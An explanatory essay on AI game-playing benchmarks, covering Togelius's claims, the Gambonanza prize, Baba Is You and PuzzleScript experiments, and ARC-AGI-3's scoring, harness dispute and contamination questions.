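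In one of these games, Cross Over, each side tries to invade the other's territory along a single track. OpenAI's o1 kept the game even at first, then made a trade that left its back line undefended. One of its pieces never left its starting square, and the opponent got past the defences and won. Many human beginners lose this way. A win rate of a third against a specialist on a new game is far from mastery, but it is not almost certain failure. The result predates the position paper by about nine months.

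### Playing from the screen

Giving an agent written rules and neatly formatted text removes much of what makes a commercial game difficult, so tests in which the agent has to look at the game are more relevant to Togelius's claim.

*GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark published in April, has 170 tasks across 34 browser games. It tested 18 combinations of a model and an interface for controlling the game. A program checks the outcome of each task from the state of the game. The best agent was far from human ability. A commenter on Manifold put the scores at 21% for the best model and 84% for humans, but the paper's abstract gives neither number, so these scores are unverified. The abstract lists slow responses, sparse feedback and mistakes that can't be undone among the difficulties. It doesn't claim that the games are new to the models, and any familiarity with them would make the poor results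 worse.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) takes in the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind has worked on its games research with commercial studios, including Hello Games and Coffee Stain Studios. A person tells the agent to do something, such as fetch an object, and researchers measure how often it succeeds. An agent could follow every instruction and still not know how to finish the game without them. Togelius's test compares the agent with a person who starts the same game without instructions. Togelius and his colleagues found that SIMA 2 fell short of that standard, but Popular Science gives no score.

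*AI GameStore* (2026), a closer imitation of the top-100 test, appeared in the same month as the position paper. It compares models with humans on 100 games modelled on the App Store and Steam charts. Each episode lasts two minutes, which is long enough to see whether a model has grasped the controls but far too short to see whether it could finish a game. The claim "not even seriously attempting" therefore needs only a small correction.

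### The Gambonanza prize

vjeux got tired of waiting for somebody to point an AI at a game on Steam and win, so his *Gambonanza* challenge offers $10,000 to anyone who does it. The game is a chess-inspired roguelite, a type of game where chance changes each run and a player usually has to start over after losing. He beat it in around two hours on his first try, playing casually, and thinks a good human can win every time.

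He picked a game well suited to machines. It has no time limit, its screens are predictable, and its animations don't matter. An agent can think for ten minutes over each move without penalty, whereas in a real-time game it would die. The agent still has to read the screen, work out the mechanics and build a strategy that fits the run.

The AI must reach the win screen at standard difficulty without human input after the game starts. vjeux forbids reading or changing the game's memory, so the AI, like the player in the corridor, has only a screen and some controls. It may write and run its own code and search the internet for general knowledge, such as how to build a chess optimiser, but it may not look up how to beat *Gambonanza*. The attempt fails if the program exits.

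Anyone claiming the money must send a screenshot of the win, the full conversations of the AI and any subagents, a trace of the winning run, and all the prompts and code. This is the best part of the protocol because it would let a reader check line by line how much help the harness gave. Most claims that an AI has finished a game can't be checked because nobody outside the team has that information.

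It is an imperfect test of mastery. The rules set no limit on time, actions or money, so an agent could take a month over a game that takes a person two hours. They also don't require a record of failed sessions, so a team could run the agent fifty times and submit only the successful session, which is a real advantage in a game with an element of chance. vjeux can switch games if *Gambonanza* turns up in training data, but he would have to find out first, and AI companies rarely publish what they train on.

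The challenge has no expiry date, and vjeux's page lists no winner. The lack of a winner is weak evidence that AI can't do it, because $10,000 is a small sum for an AI company, and a hobbyist might spend a good part of it on computing before getting a win. A win would be more informative, although *Gambonanza* is much easier than the puzzle games in the forecast.

### Which of Togelius's claims still hold

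The paper's claim of "almost certain failure" was already too strong for short, turn-based games with written rules when the paper came out. By September 2026, it was also wrong for some games without written rules. That month, a general commercial model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which gives the player no instructions.

Progress on discovering hidden rules has been uneven, though. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covers DiG-bench ("Discovery in Games") in *Import AI 469*, an August issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2026). He considers some of the models' discoveries fairly impressive but calls a 20% success rate on the benchmark's Tier 7 pretty poor, given that individual humans managed 100%. The 100% reflects what some people achieved, which is a higher standard than the average player. Clark guesses that AI will match humans on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027.

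The claim that current methods don't suit the problem looks weaker than it did in February. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't prove that language models can fully solve the problem, but it would be surprising if the method had already reached its limit. There may also be ways around the difficulties the paper describes. A model that picks every move itself has to reason while a real-time game keeps going, and it typically needs more training to improve at a new game. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* instead has the agent improve through code, so it can do the slow reasoning between attempts and leave the playing to a program.

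The top-100 claim is much better supported. None of these results shows one system finishing a wide range of unfamiliar commercial games in human time, or even coming close. The tests that models do well on have short games, clean inputs or both, and *GameWorld*'s results suggest that having to see and act for itself still makes a large difference to how well a model plays. A hard puzzle game such as *The Witness* would add many hours of play, during which the model must remember what it has learned. Togelius complains that models can't accumulate knowledge over a long session, and a high score on a set of small games doesn't show that they can.

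It is less clear what we can learn about AGI from this research. Some researchers think that even an unseen game is too easy a test, because its rules stay the same while the player learns them. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, want agents to face rule changes without warning, earlier data or a model of the game. (Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to.) In the corridor, for example, the door might stop accepting the key after the third win. If the real world is like that, we would learn less about AGI from success at ordinary games than Togelius hopes.

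Failure at games may also be a weaker sign of AI's limits than Togelius thinks, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Togelius himself. In November 2026, while recruiting for a new lab, he wrote in *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026) that AI agents had gone in two years from mediocre at coding and terrible at maths to "in some senses, superhuman at both". He reported that an agent can now turn a research idea into a finished paper, or come up with the idea too. In his field, these papers are usually solid, dull and badly written, about as good as what was once a respectable first paper from a PhD student. In February he had explained agents' success at coding by pointing to programming's clear rules and quick feedback. It is harder to explain a whole research paper that way, and Cotra's case for automated research coming before general game playing needs systems of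 roughly this kind. Erdil could point to the dullness of the papers, since the agents Togelius describes make incremental progress on minor problems. Togelius also still expects researchers to need a good understanding of their subject to guide the agents.

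## Baba Is You and PuzzleScript games

Puzzle games on a small grid lack several obstacles that AI meets in commercial games. The player sees the whole level at once, nothing moves until the player does, and the player can usually move in only four directions. Most language models still did badly at them in 2025.

Researchers have paid particular attention to *Baba Is You* (2019), by the Finnish developer Arvi Teikari. The rules of each level are written on the board in words that the player can push. For example, walls are solid only while the words WALL IS STOP line up from left to right or top to bottom, so the player can open a way through the walls by pushing one of the words out of line.

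### A level in ten moves

This small level, made up for illustration, uses the game's standard rules:

```
BABA  IS    YOU   .     .     #     .
.     .     .     .     .     #     .
WALL  IS    STOP  .     WIN   #     flag
.     .     baba  .     .     #     .
```

The words in capitals are tiles that Baba can push, each `#` is a piece of wall, and nothing can leave the board. BABA IS YOU means the player controls Baba. No sentence sets a win condition yet, and the flag is a decoy because the level has no FLAG word.

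To win, the player has to make something WIN and then touch it. The only nouns are BABA and WALL, both in the first column, and Baba can't get to their left to push them out, so the player has to bring WIN to them. Baba can push it left only from the square on its right, which is inside the wall.

| Moves | What happens | Rules in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1: up | Baba pushes STOP out of its sentence | BABA IS YOU |
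| 2–5: down, right, right, right | Baba passes below WIN and walks into the wall | BABA IS YOU |
| 6: up | Baba is now inside the wall, just right of WIN | BABA IS YOU |
| 7–8: left, left | Baba pushes WIN into the space that STOP left | BABA IS YOU, WALL IS WIN |
| 9–10: right, right | Baba walks back to the wall and wins | |

The first move seems to clear a path to the flag, but reaching the flag does nothing. The move is useful because it lets Baba stand inside the wall and push WIN from the right, so that two moves later the wall is the goal.

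The level is also easy to ruin. If the player starts by pushing WIN up twice, it ends up in the top row, and Baba can't get above it to push it down again. BABA IS YOU is stuck in the corner of that row, so WIN can never become part of a sentence. No message appears, and the player can go on walking around a level that is already lost. (The game has an undo button, but players have to realise that they need it.)

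### How hard is the search?

With four directions to choose from, there are 4^10, or about a million, sequences of ten moves. Solutions to real levels can be much longer. *Baba is Eval* (2025), a hobbyist's write-up of connecting a language model to the game, gives a 162-move solution to a bonus level called Submerged Ruins. There are about 10^97 sequences of that length.

A search program doesn't have to try every sequence of moves, because many lead to the same position. Breadth-first search looks at every position one move away, then every new position two moves away, and so on, without exploring any position twice. The number of positions still grows quickly, since each extra movable tile can multiply it by nearly the number of squares on the board. Dead ends waste much of the search. A program that doesn't detect that WIN is stuck in the top row will keep trying every arrangement of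 the other words.

The classic example is Sokoban, where a warehouse keeper pushes crates onto targets but can't pull them, so a crate pushed into a corner stays there. The computer scientist Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that a computer can efficiently translate any other problem in the class into a Sokoban level. A fast method for solving all Sokoban levels would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

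The theorem has little bearing on the levels people actually play. It covers every possible level as the boards grow, including those whose shortest solutions are exponentially long. Designers make levels that somebody can finish, so some line of reasoning usually rules out most of the moves. In the small level above, it is enough to notice that WIN has to go left. The theorem also applies equally to humans and computers, so it can't explain why humans would do better.

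### Search against learning in PuzzleScript

PuzzleScript, a free engine for making grid puzzles, offers a way to test this on many games at once. Stephen Lavelle, who later made *Stephen's Sausage Roll*, released it in 2013. A PuzzleScript game is a short text file, and its rules describe how small patterns on the board change each turn. The whole of Sokoban's pushing takes one line:

`[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]`

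If the player moves towards an adjacent crate, the crate moves in the same direction. A small change to this rule makes a different game. In one variant, *Okosban*, the player pushes a crate forward by walking away from it.

In *PuzzleJAX*, Earle, Todd and colleagues, including Togelius (2025), rebuilt the PuzzleScript engine so that AI systems could play its games quickly. They compared several kinds of player on about a dozen games. Breadth-first search, limited to a million positions, completely solved half of them. It struggled in games such as *Notsnake*, where each step flips the colour of a square and the number of possible boards grows very quickly. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the best general game playing programs, did poorly because its random moves almost never solve a puzzle that needs an exact sequence.

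The reinforcement learning agents earned rewards for getting closer to the winning condition, which often led them into traps. In *Atlas Shrank*, the player has to carry boulders to build stairs to a door. The agents tended to walk to the spot directly below the door and stay there, because every useful next step took them further from the door.

The language models received each level as text, with the game's rules, and had ten attempts of up to 100 moves. OpenAI's o3-mini won every attempt at *Slidings*, a game with short solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 won 91%. But o3-mini won only 50% of its attempts at basic Sokoban and 25% at a version in which three crates in a row disappear. All the models did badly on four of the games.

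The comparison is unfair to the language models because they could not remember or undo their earlier moves, while a search program records every position and can return to any of them. The limit of 100 moves was also tight, since people's solutions to *Atlas Shrank* averaged about 99. Those solutions came from a small online study that recorded only successes, so there is no human success rate for comparison. Earle and colleagues note that the results need updating with newer models.

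### Four sources of failure

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. In the ten-move level, a model could fail in at least four ways:

- **Reading the grid:** it thinks WIN is one column further left than it is.
- **Inferring the rules:** it doesn't realise that Baba can stand inside a wall once WALL IS STOP is broken.
- **Planning the pushes:** it knows that WIN has to go left but gets it stuck in the top row.
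- **Finding the insight:** it never considers making the wall the goal.

The best evidence on reading comes from *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 commercial games. Its *Baba Is You* task is a single stage, with partial credit for steps such as breaking WALL IS STOP. The text version gives the coordinates of every tile and lists the active rules. Some models also played from a screenshot alone, or from the text and screenshot together.

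| Player | Text | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 20 | 86.7 |
| o3-mini | 73.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 6.7 | 20 |

Three human novices also averaged 100. The averages and spreads are consistent with three runs per model, so Gemini seems to have finished the stage twice with text and Claude once. No model finished it from screenshots alone. This suggests that reading the screen was a serious obstacle, although the models also had to work out from the screenshot which rules were active. GPT-4o must have had other problems too, because it never got more than partial credit even with text.

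Inferring rules is harder to isolate, because models already know a lot about *Baba Is You* and testers often explain the rest. In *Baba Is AI*, Cloos et al. (2024) found that GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models failed badly when they had to change and combine rules. In *Baba is LLM*, Van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025) gave six models 14 levels as text grids and sorted their mistakes by reasoning step. GPT-4o did best, but the models had trouble distinguishing a word from the thing it names, such as the tile WALL, which Baba can push, from a wall, which Baba can't. Extra training on the game made two of the models better at analysing levels but not much better at solving them, so knowing the rules was not enough. The study has no human baseline.

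*Baba is Eval* shows several failures at once. In July 2025, its author gave Claude 4 a text grid and let it send moves to the real game. It could reliably solve only the introductory level, by moving right eight times. On the next few levels it lost track of the rules, misjudged which paths were blocked and failed to notice when it had already lost. (The video of Claude solving the second level was staged, as the write-up admits, with a tutorial that gave it every move.)

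A later hobby project, *Baba is Agent* (2026), removed some of these difficulties. Its tools listed the active rules and found the shortest path to any square, so the models mostly had to push objects and find the insight needed to solve each level. In May 2026, eight models each had one attempt of up to 20 minutes at each of the first eight levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 seven and Claude Opus 4.7 five.

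One of these levels has a barrier of deadly skulls that the player can't disable. The solution is to notice that some pieces of wall are already on the far side and make WALL IS YOU, so that the player controls the walls instead. All three of those models found this solution. GPT-5.5 failed only on a level that *Baba is Agent* describes as conceptually simple but full of precise movement. Each model had one attempt per level, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the best models had at least as much trouble with long sequences of pushes as with insight.

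### What 2026 models can do

Two months later, the scores were much higher. In *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Migdał and Grabowski extracted the game's levels and logic and had models play the levels through text commands, including undo and restart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 solved all eight introductory levels in all three attempts.

The second area, the Lake, is harder and has 15 levels. Migdał (2026) published these results in August in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*. They come from one attempt at each level, and the times and costs include failed attempts.

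| Model | Levels solved | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 2 h 36 min | $53.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 6 h 46 min | $61.96 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 | 9 h 11 min | $55.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 9 h 16 min | $31.42 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 20 h 16 min | $46.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 | 22 h 7 min | $8.48 |

Fable 5 took eleven minutes to solve Submerged Ruins, the level with the 162-move solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved every introductory level in May, solved only 8 of the 15 levels in the second area. No model solved Sunken Temple, a bonus level.

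The human baseline is one streamer, Vinny, who played the game live on the day it came out. He was about four times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, and he solved Sunken Temple. He played the levels in order, so each one taught him something for the next. The models started every level from scratch, which makes the comparison unfair to them and means the benchmark doesn't test whether they learn over a long game. The two areas together have 23 of the game's more than 200 levels, all of them early, so nobody has yet shown that an AI can master *Baba Is You*.

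The game isn't new to the models either. Solutions have been online since 2019, and the models recognised the game from the board without being told its name. Migdał and Grabowski had Fable 5 check 522 winning runs for memorised solutions. It found only one run in which a model recalled a walkthrough, which was for the wrong level, and that model then won by ordinary search. Fable 5 was itself one of the models tested, but some of the failures also suggest that the models weren't winning from memory. Gemini 3.5 Flash confidently identified a level as "Prison", used that level's solution and failed because it was on a different level. General knowledge of the game did help, such as knowing that a player wins immediately when the same object is both YOU and WIN.

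The failures also varied with the model. *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, a follow-up by Migdał and Grabowski, describes Gemini 3.6 Flash making 1,870 tool calls on a single level without getting anywhere. They stopped it after the run had cost about $260, with six Lake levels solved. Claude models sometimes tried to work out a whole solution before making any move, and Fable 5 ran out of tokens on Sunken Temple this way. Both problems look more like bad habits than a fixed limit on ability. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released soon afterwards, acted less hastily and solved 14 levels.

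Nobody appears to have published *Baba Is You* results for the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Nor does anyone appear to have published runs of 2026 models on *Stephen's Sausage Roll* or *The Witness*. The Lake results make success at *Stephen's Sausage Roll* somewhat more likely, since it too has simple controls and requires long plans. They are weaker evidence about *The Witness*, where the player explores a three-dimensional world and has to notice that a shadow is a clue.

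### Would a solver count?

A programmer could avoid most of these problems by writing a solver for *Baba Is You*, with the game's rules built in and some tests for lost positions. If it solved Sunken Temple after examining a few thousand positions, that would show the level's size isn't why the language models fail. But it wouldn't show that a machine can play games in general, because the programmer would have done the reading and worked out the rules, and the program couldn't play *The Witness*.

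A PuzzleScript solver is more general, because it can read the rules of thousands of games. But it needs those rules in PuzzleScript's own language, much as programs in the General Game Playing competition need theirs in a formal language. The levels that are hard to solve by search can also differ from the ones people find hard. According to Earle and colleagues, Lavelle has worried that a solver built into PuzzleScript's editor might encourage designers to make levels that are complex for tree search and not much fun for humans.

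A model that writes its own solver is harder to judge. It might try a few dozen moves in an unfamiliar game, write a program that imitates the rules, use the program to search for a solution, and then play that solution in the real game. The closest documented example comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning its moves. That is most of the method, but Astra could have done it without a separate search program. The *Baba Is You* models could also have written solvers, since they ran in coding harnesses, and the published scores don't distinguish runs with a solver from runs without one.

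Such a win arguably counts because nobody gave the model the rules or the solver. It had to work out how the game behaves, which is much of what makes an unfamiliar game hard, and it could do the same with the next game. People use tools too, and someone who plans a level on graph paper is still playing it. vjeux's rules for *Gambonanza* explicitly let the AI write and run its own code.

The case against is that search can replace insight. A program would find the ten moves in the small level without anything like the thought that a wall could be the goal. Earle and colleagues consider playing these games as a human would, without trying huge numbers of positions more or less blindly, an unsolved problem. The method also requires a game that a short program can imitate, and much of the world isn't like that. And in a game as well known as *Baba Is You*, the model might write the rules from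 memory instead of inferring them.

A win with a self-written solver should count towards mastery if the game is unseen, the model writes the program during the run and the total cost is reasonable. The model has still finished the game, but the win would be better evidence of rule inference and programming than of insight. To separate these abilities, researchers could give the same model a set of unseen games twice, in fresh runs, once with the ability to run code and once without. If it did much worse without code, its wins with code probably came mostly from search.

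Cotra's narrow AI researchers would be good programmers. If programming skill is enough to finish puzzle games by writing solvers, they might master many grid puzzles without special training for games. The puzzle games most likely to be mastered after research is automated would then be those that are hard to simulate, such as *The Witness*.

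## ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games

A model's training data may include solutions to *Baba Is You*. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to rule this out, using 135 new puzzle games, 110 of which are private.

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, argued in 2019 that a test of general intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how well it does one task. The foundation therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An AI that could replace an AI company's whole staff would not be AGI under this definition if it needed thousands of attempts to learn a simple game.

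### Playing without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The controls are up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and each game uses only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts. The model learns from a short prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

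Each game has at least six levels, which the player must solve in order. The first is a tutorial easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In the public game tu93, for example, the player must find a way through a maze, deal with guards and avoid moving patrols.

The designers could rely only on what almost everyone knows, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They couldn't use letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go", so people lose much of the advantage they have in commercial games.

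Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two games, the team asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. The team also tried up to a million random moves in each game to make sure luck alone wouldn't solve any level after the tutorial.

The 25 public games show the format. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models. The developers of those models could in principle see the games, which pass through their servers. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less. One prize-winning entrant told ARC Prize (2026) that results on the public games were a poor guide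 to results on the private ones.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants had 90 minutes to play a series of games, with one attempt at each, and ARC Prize asked them to stop each attempt after 20 minutes. They received at least $115, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

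The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35, another public game. Across all the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (about 42%) succeeded, and the private games are harder. Alberto's July newsletter post, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts human scores reliably above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

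Many people who failed didn't try for long. Half of the unsuccessful attempts that ended within 20 minutes lasted less than 4.7 minutes, while the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. Quitting was often sensible, since another game was waiting and only $5 was at stake. The failure rate therefore probably makes the games look harder than they are.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions the player needs to finish each level, compared with a human baseline. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level score is

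(*h* / *a*)²

For example, if the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it is half as efficient and scores 25%. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 4%, and if it doesn't finish the level, it scores zero.

Later levels count for more. The paper's own examples use five levels, weighted 1 to 5, and the game score is the weighted average. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes 40 actions instead of 20 on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

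(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 100% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) / 15 ≈ 47%

An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which can offset a slow level elsewhere. (That limit comes from the paper's text. Its formula caps efficiency at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow about 132%.) No game can score above 100%, and an agent that skips the last level can't make up for it with speed. The benchmark score is the average across games.

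ARC Prize changed these rules on 14 April 2026, three weeks after the launch, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline for each level changed from the second-best human to the median of those who finished it, and the cap on a level score rose from 100% to 115%. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person 14, an agent that took 20 would have scored 25% before the change and 49% after it.

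One reason was that a lucky human run had set the standard for everyone on at least one level, where an early choice made without enough information could put the best result out of reach. The old cap also meant that a player who far outperformed the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The rescoring changed which model ranked first at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. Under the new rules, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%.

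momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on a discussion forum, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure to get the result they wanted. The criticism of the human figure is partly right. The baseline comes only from people who finished the level, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The scoring rule doesn't explain the low AI scores, though. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. A model with 0.50% overall must have left nearly all of the harder levels unfinished.

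### From 0.50% to 62.7%

These are the main scores on the semi-private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model and reasoning effort | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6, max | Standard | 0.50% |
| Around 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high | Standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, max | Standard | 62.7% |
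| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both spring models that scored below Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto wrote that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. On one of the two harnesses, progress was even faster than that. Nobody appears to have published a Standard score above Astra's since.

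Specialised agents had scored higher than this early on. In August 2025, ARC Prize held a competition with three hidden games from a preview version. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58%. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's because the games and scoring were different. The network won mostly by trying many actions, which the final scoring penalises. General models have since reached far higher scores with less exploration.

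The rise from Opus 5 to Astra looks a little larger than it was because the scores come from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was only time to test Opus 5 at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own high setting. "High" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies, but 30% to 55% is probably a fairer comparison than 30% to 63%.

### The dispute over harnesses

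Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model on the same day. The difference was how much the model could remember.

In the Standard harness, a model reasons privately and then writes a short reply containing its next action. Only the reply carries over to the next turn, so a model that has worked out how a patrol moves has to write this down in its reply or work it out again. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages, including any notes the model wrote in them.

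The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between turns. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Astra's developer, OpenAI, provides both features to anyone who builds on its models, and neither contains information about the games.

OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness was holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. Turning on the two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores aren't comparable because Opus 5's comes from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder also raises the unresolved possibility that ARC Prize may have measured Sol's official 7.8% through an older OpenAI interface, without features that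 Anthropic's interface already had. If so, some of the jump from Sol to Opus 5 in the table came from the test conditions.

Chollet replied that a harness is not allowed if it was built specifically for the benchmark or includes knowledge of its format. He said general settings that every customer can use are acceptable, even if they differ between companies, provided that everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score from September.

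The paper argues against trusting custom harnesses because their gains don't carry over to games the builders haven't seen. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. This example is weaker than it looks, because neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses, and bp35 was one of the two hardest public games for people too.

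Astra's 99.9% is easy to misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many articles, including one of the site's own, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard score.

The Next Web's headline is an overstatement, however. The same two features raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, even on easier games. Most of the difference between that score and 99.9% must come from the model.

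Only the Standard scores show how fast models improved between March and September. But the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of whether an AI can finish an unfamiliar puzzle game, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too, and Astra hasn't done that.

If the semi-private games are about as long as the public ones, Astra must have finished all 55 of them to average 99.9%. Failing only the last level of one ten-level game would have lowered the average by about 0.3 points, and failing the last level of a shorter game would have lowered it by more.

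### What the replays show

ARC Prize can replay each game alongside the model's notes to check whether a high score came from understanding or lucky guessing. Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports ARC Prize's observation that Opus 4.8 treated what it saw as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated it as pictures. Opus 4.8 could solve early levels this way but still scored only 1.5%.

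According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do before. It finished five public games that no model had finished, four of them at or above human level, bringing the total to six out of 25.

Astra's notes were denser. In one game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, it planned a sequence of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about 52% fewer actions per level on average. Models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they understood how a game worked, and otherwise got stuck. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded.

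ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code, which Astra used to build its own solvers. Without being given the rules of tu93, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This is the clearest documented case of a model working out an unfamiliar game and then writing a program to play it. But Astra achieved the high scores in the table without PRO-LONG's coding tools.

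Astra was efficient in actions but expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### Did developers train for the test?

Keeping games private stops a model from memorising them. It doesn't stop a company from training a model on thousands of similar games.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a company could have done this with the two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used static grids. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a private test puzzle is no longer very new to the model.

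The authors believe that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Their main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The older benchmarks represent each colour by a number, and ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor which number stood for which colour. Yet the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This shows that it had seen ARC puzzles, but not how much they had helped it.

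Opus 5 drew similar suspicion because Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the sudden improvement. The Decoder suggests the company could have paid people to label useful actions and failed attempts in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring and finding rules. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model this way.

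If Opus 5 had become much better at unfamiliar puzzles in general, it should also have improved a lot on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games (not Blow's *The Witness*). It scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models, which ARC Prize had put at around 20%.

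In one of Ning's games, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning considered this pattern consistent with training on data from the same genre, although one can't tell from his benchmark what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, objected that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated step backwards. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored much lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress in coding, where models first mastered the best-known benchmark, then became more widely useful as researchers added harder cases.

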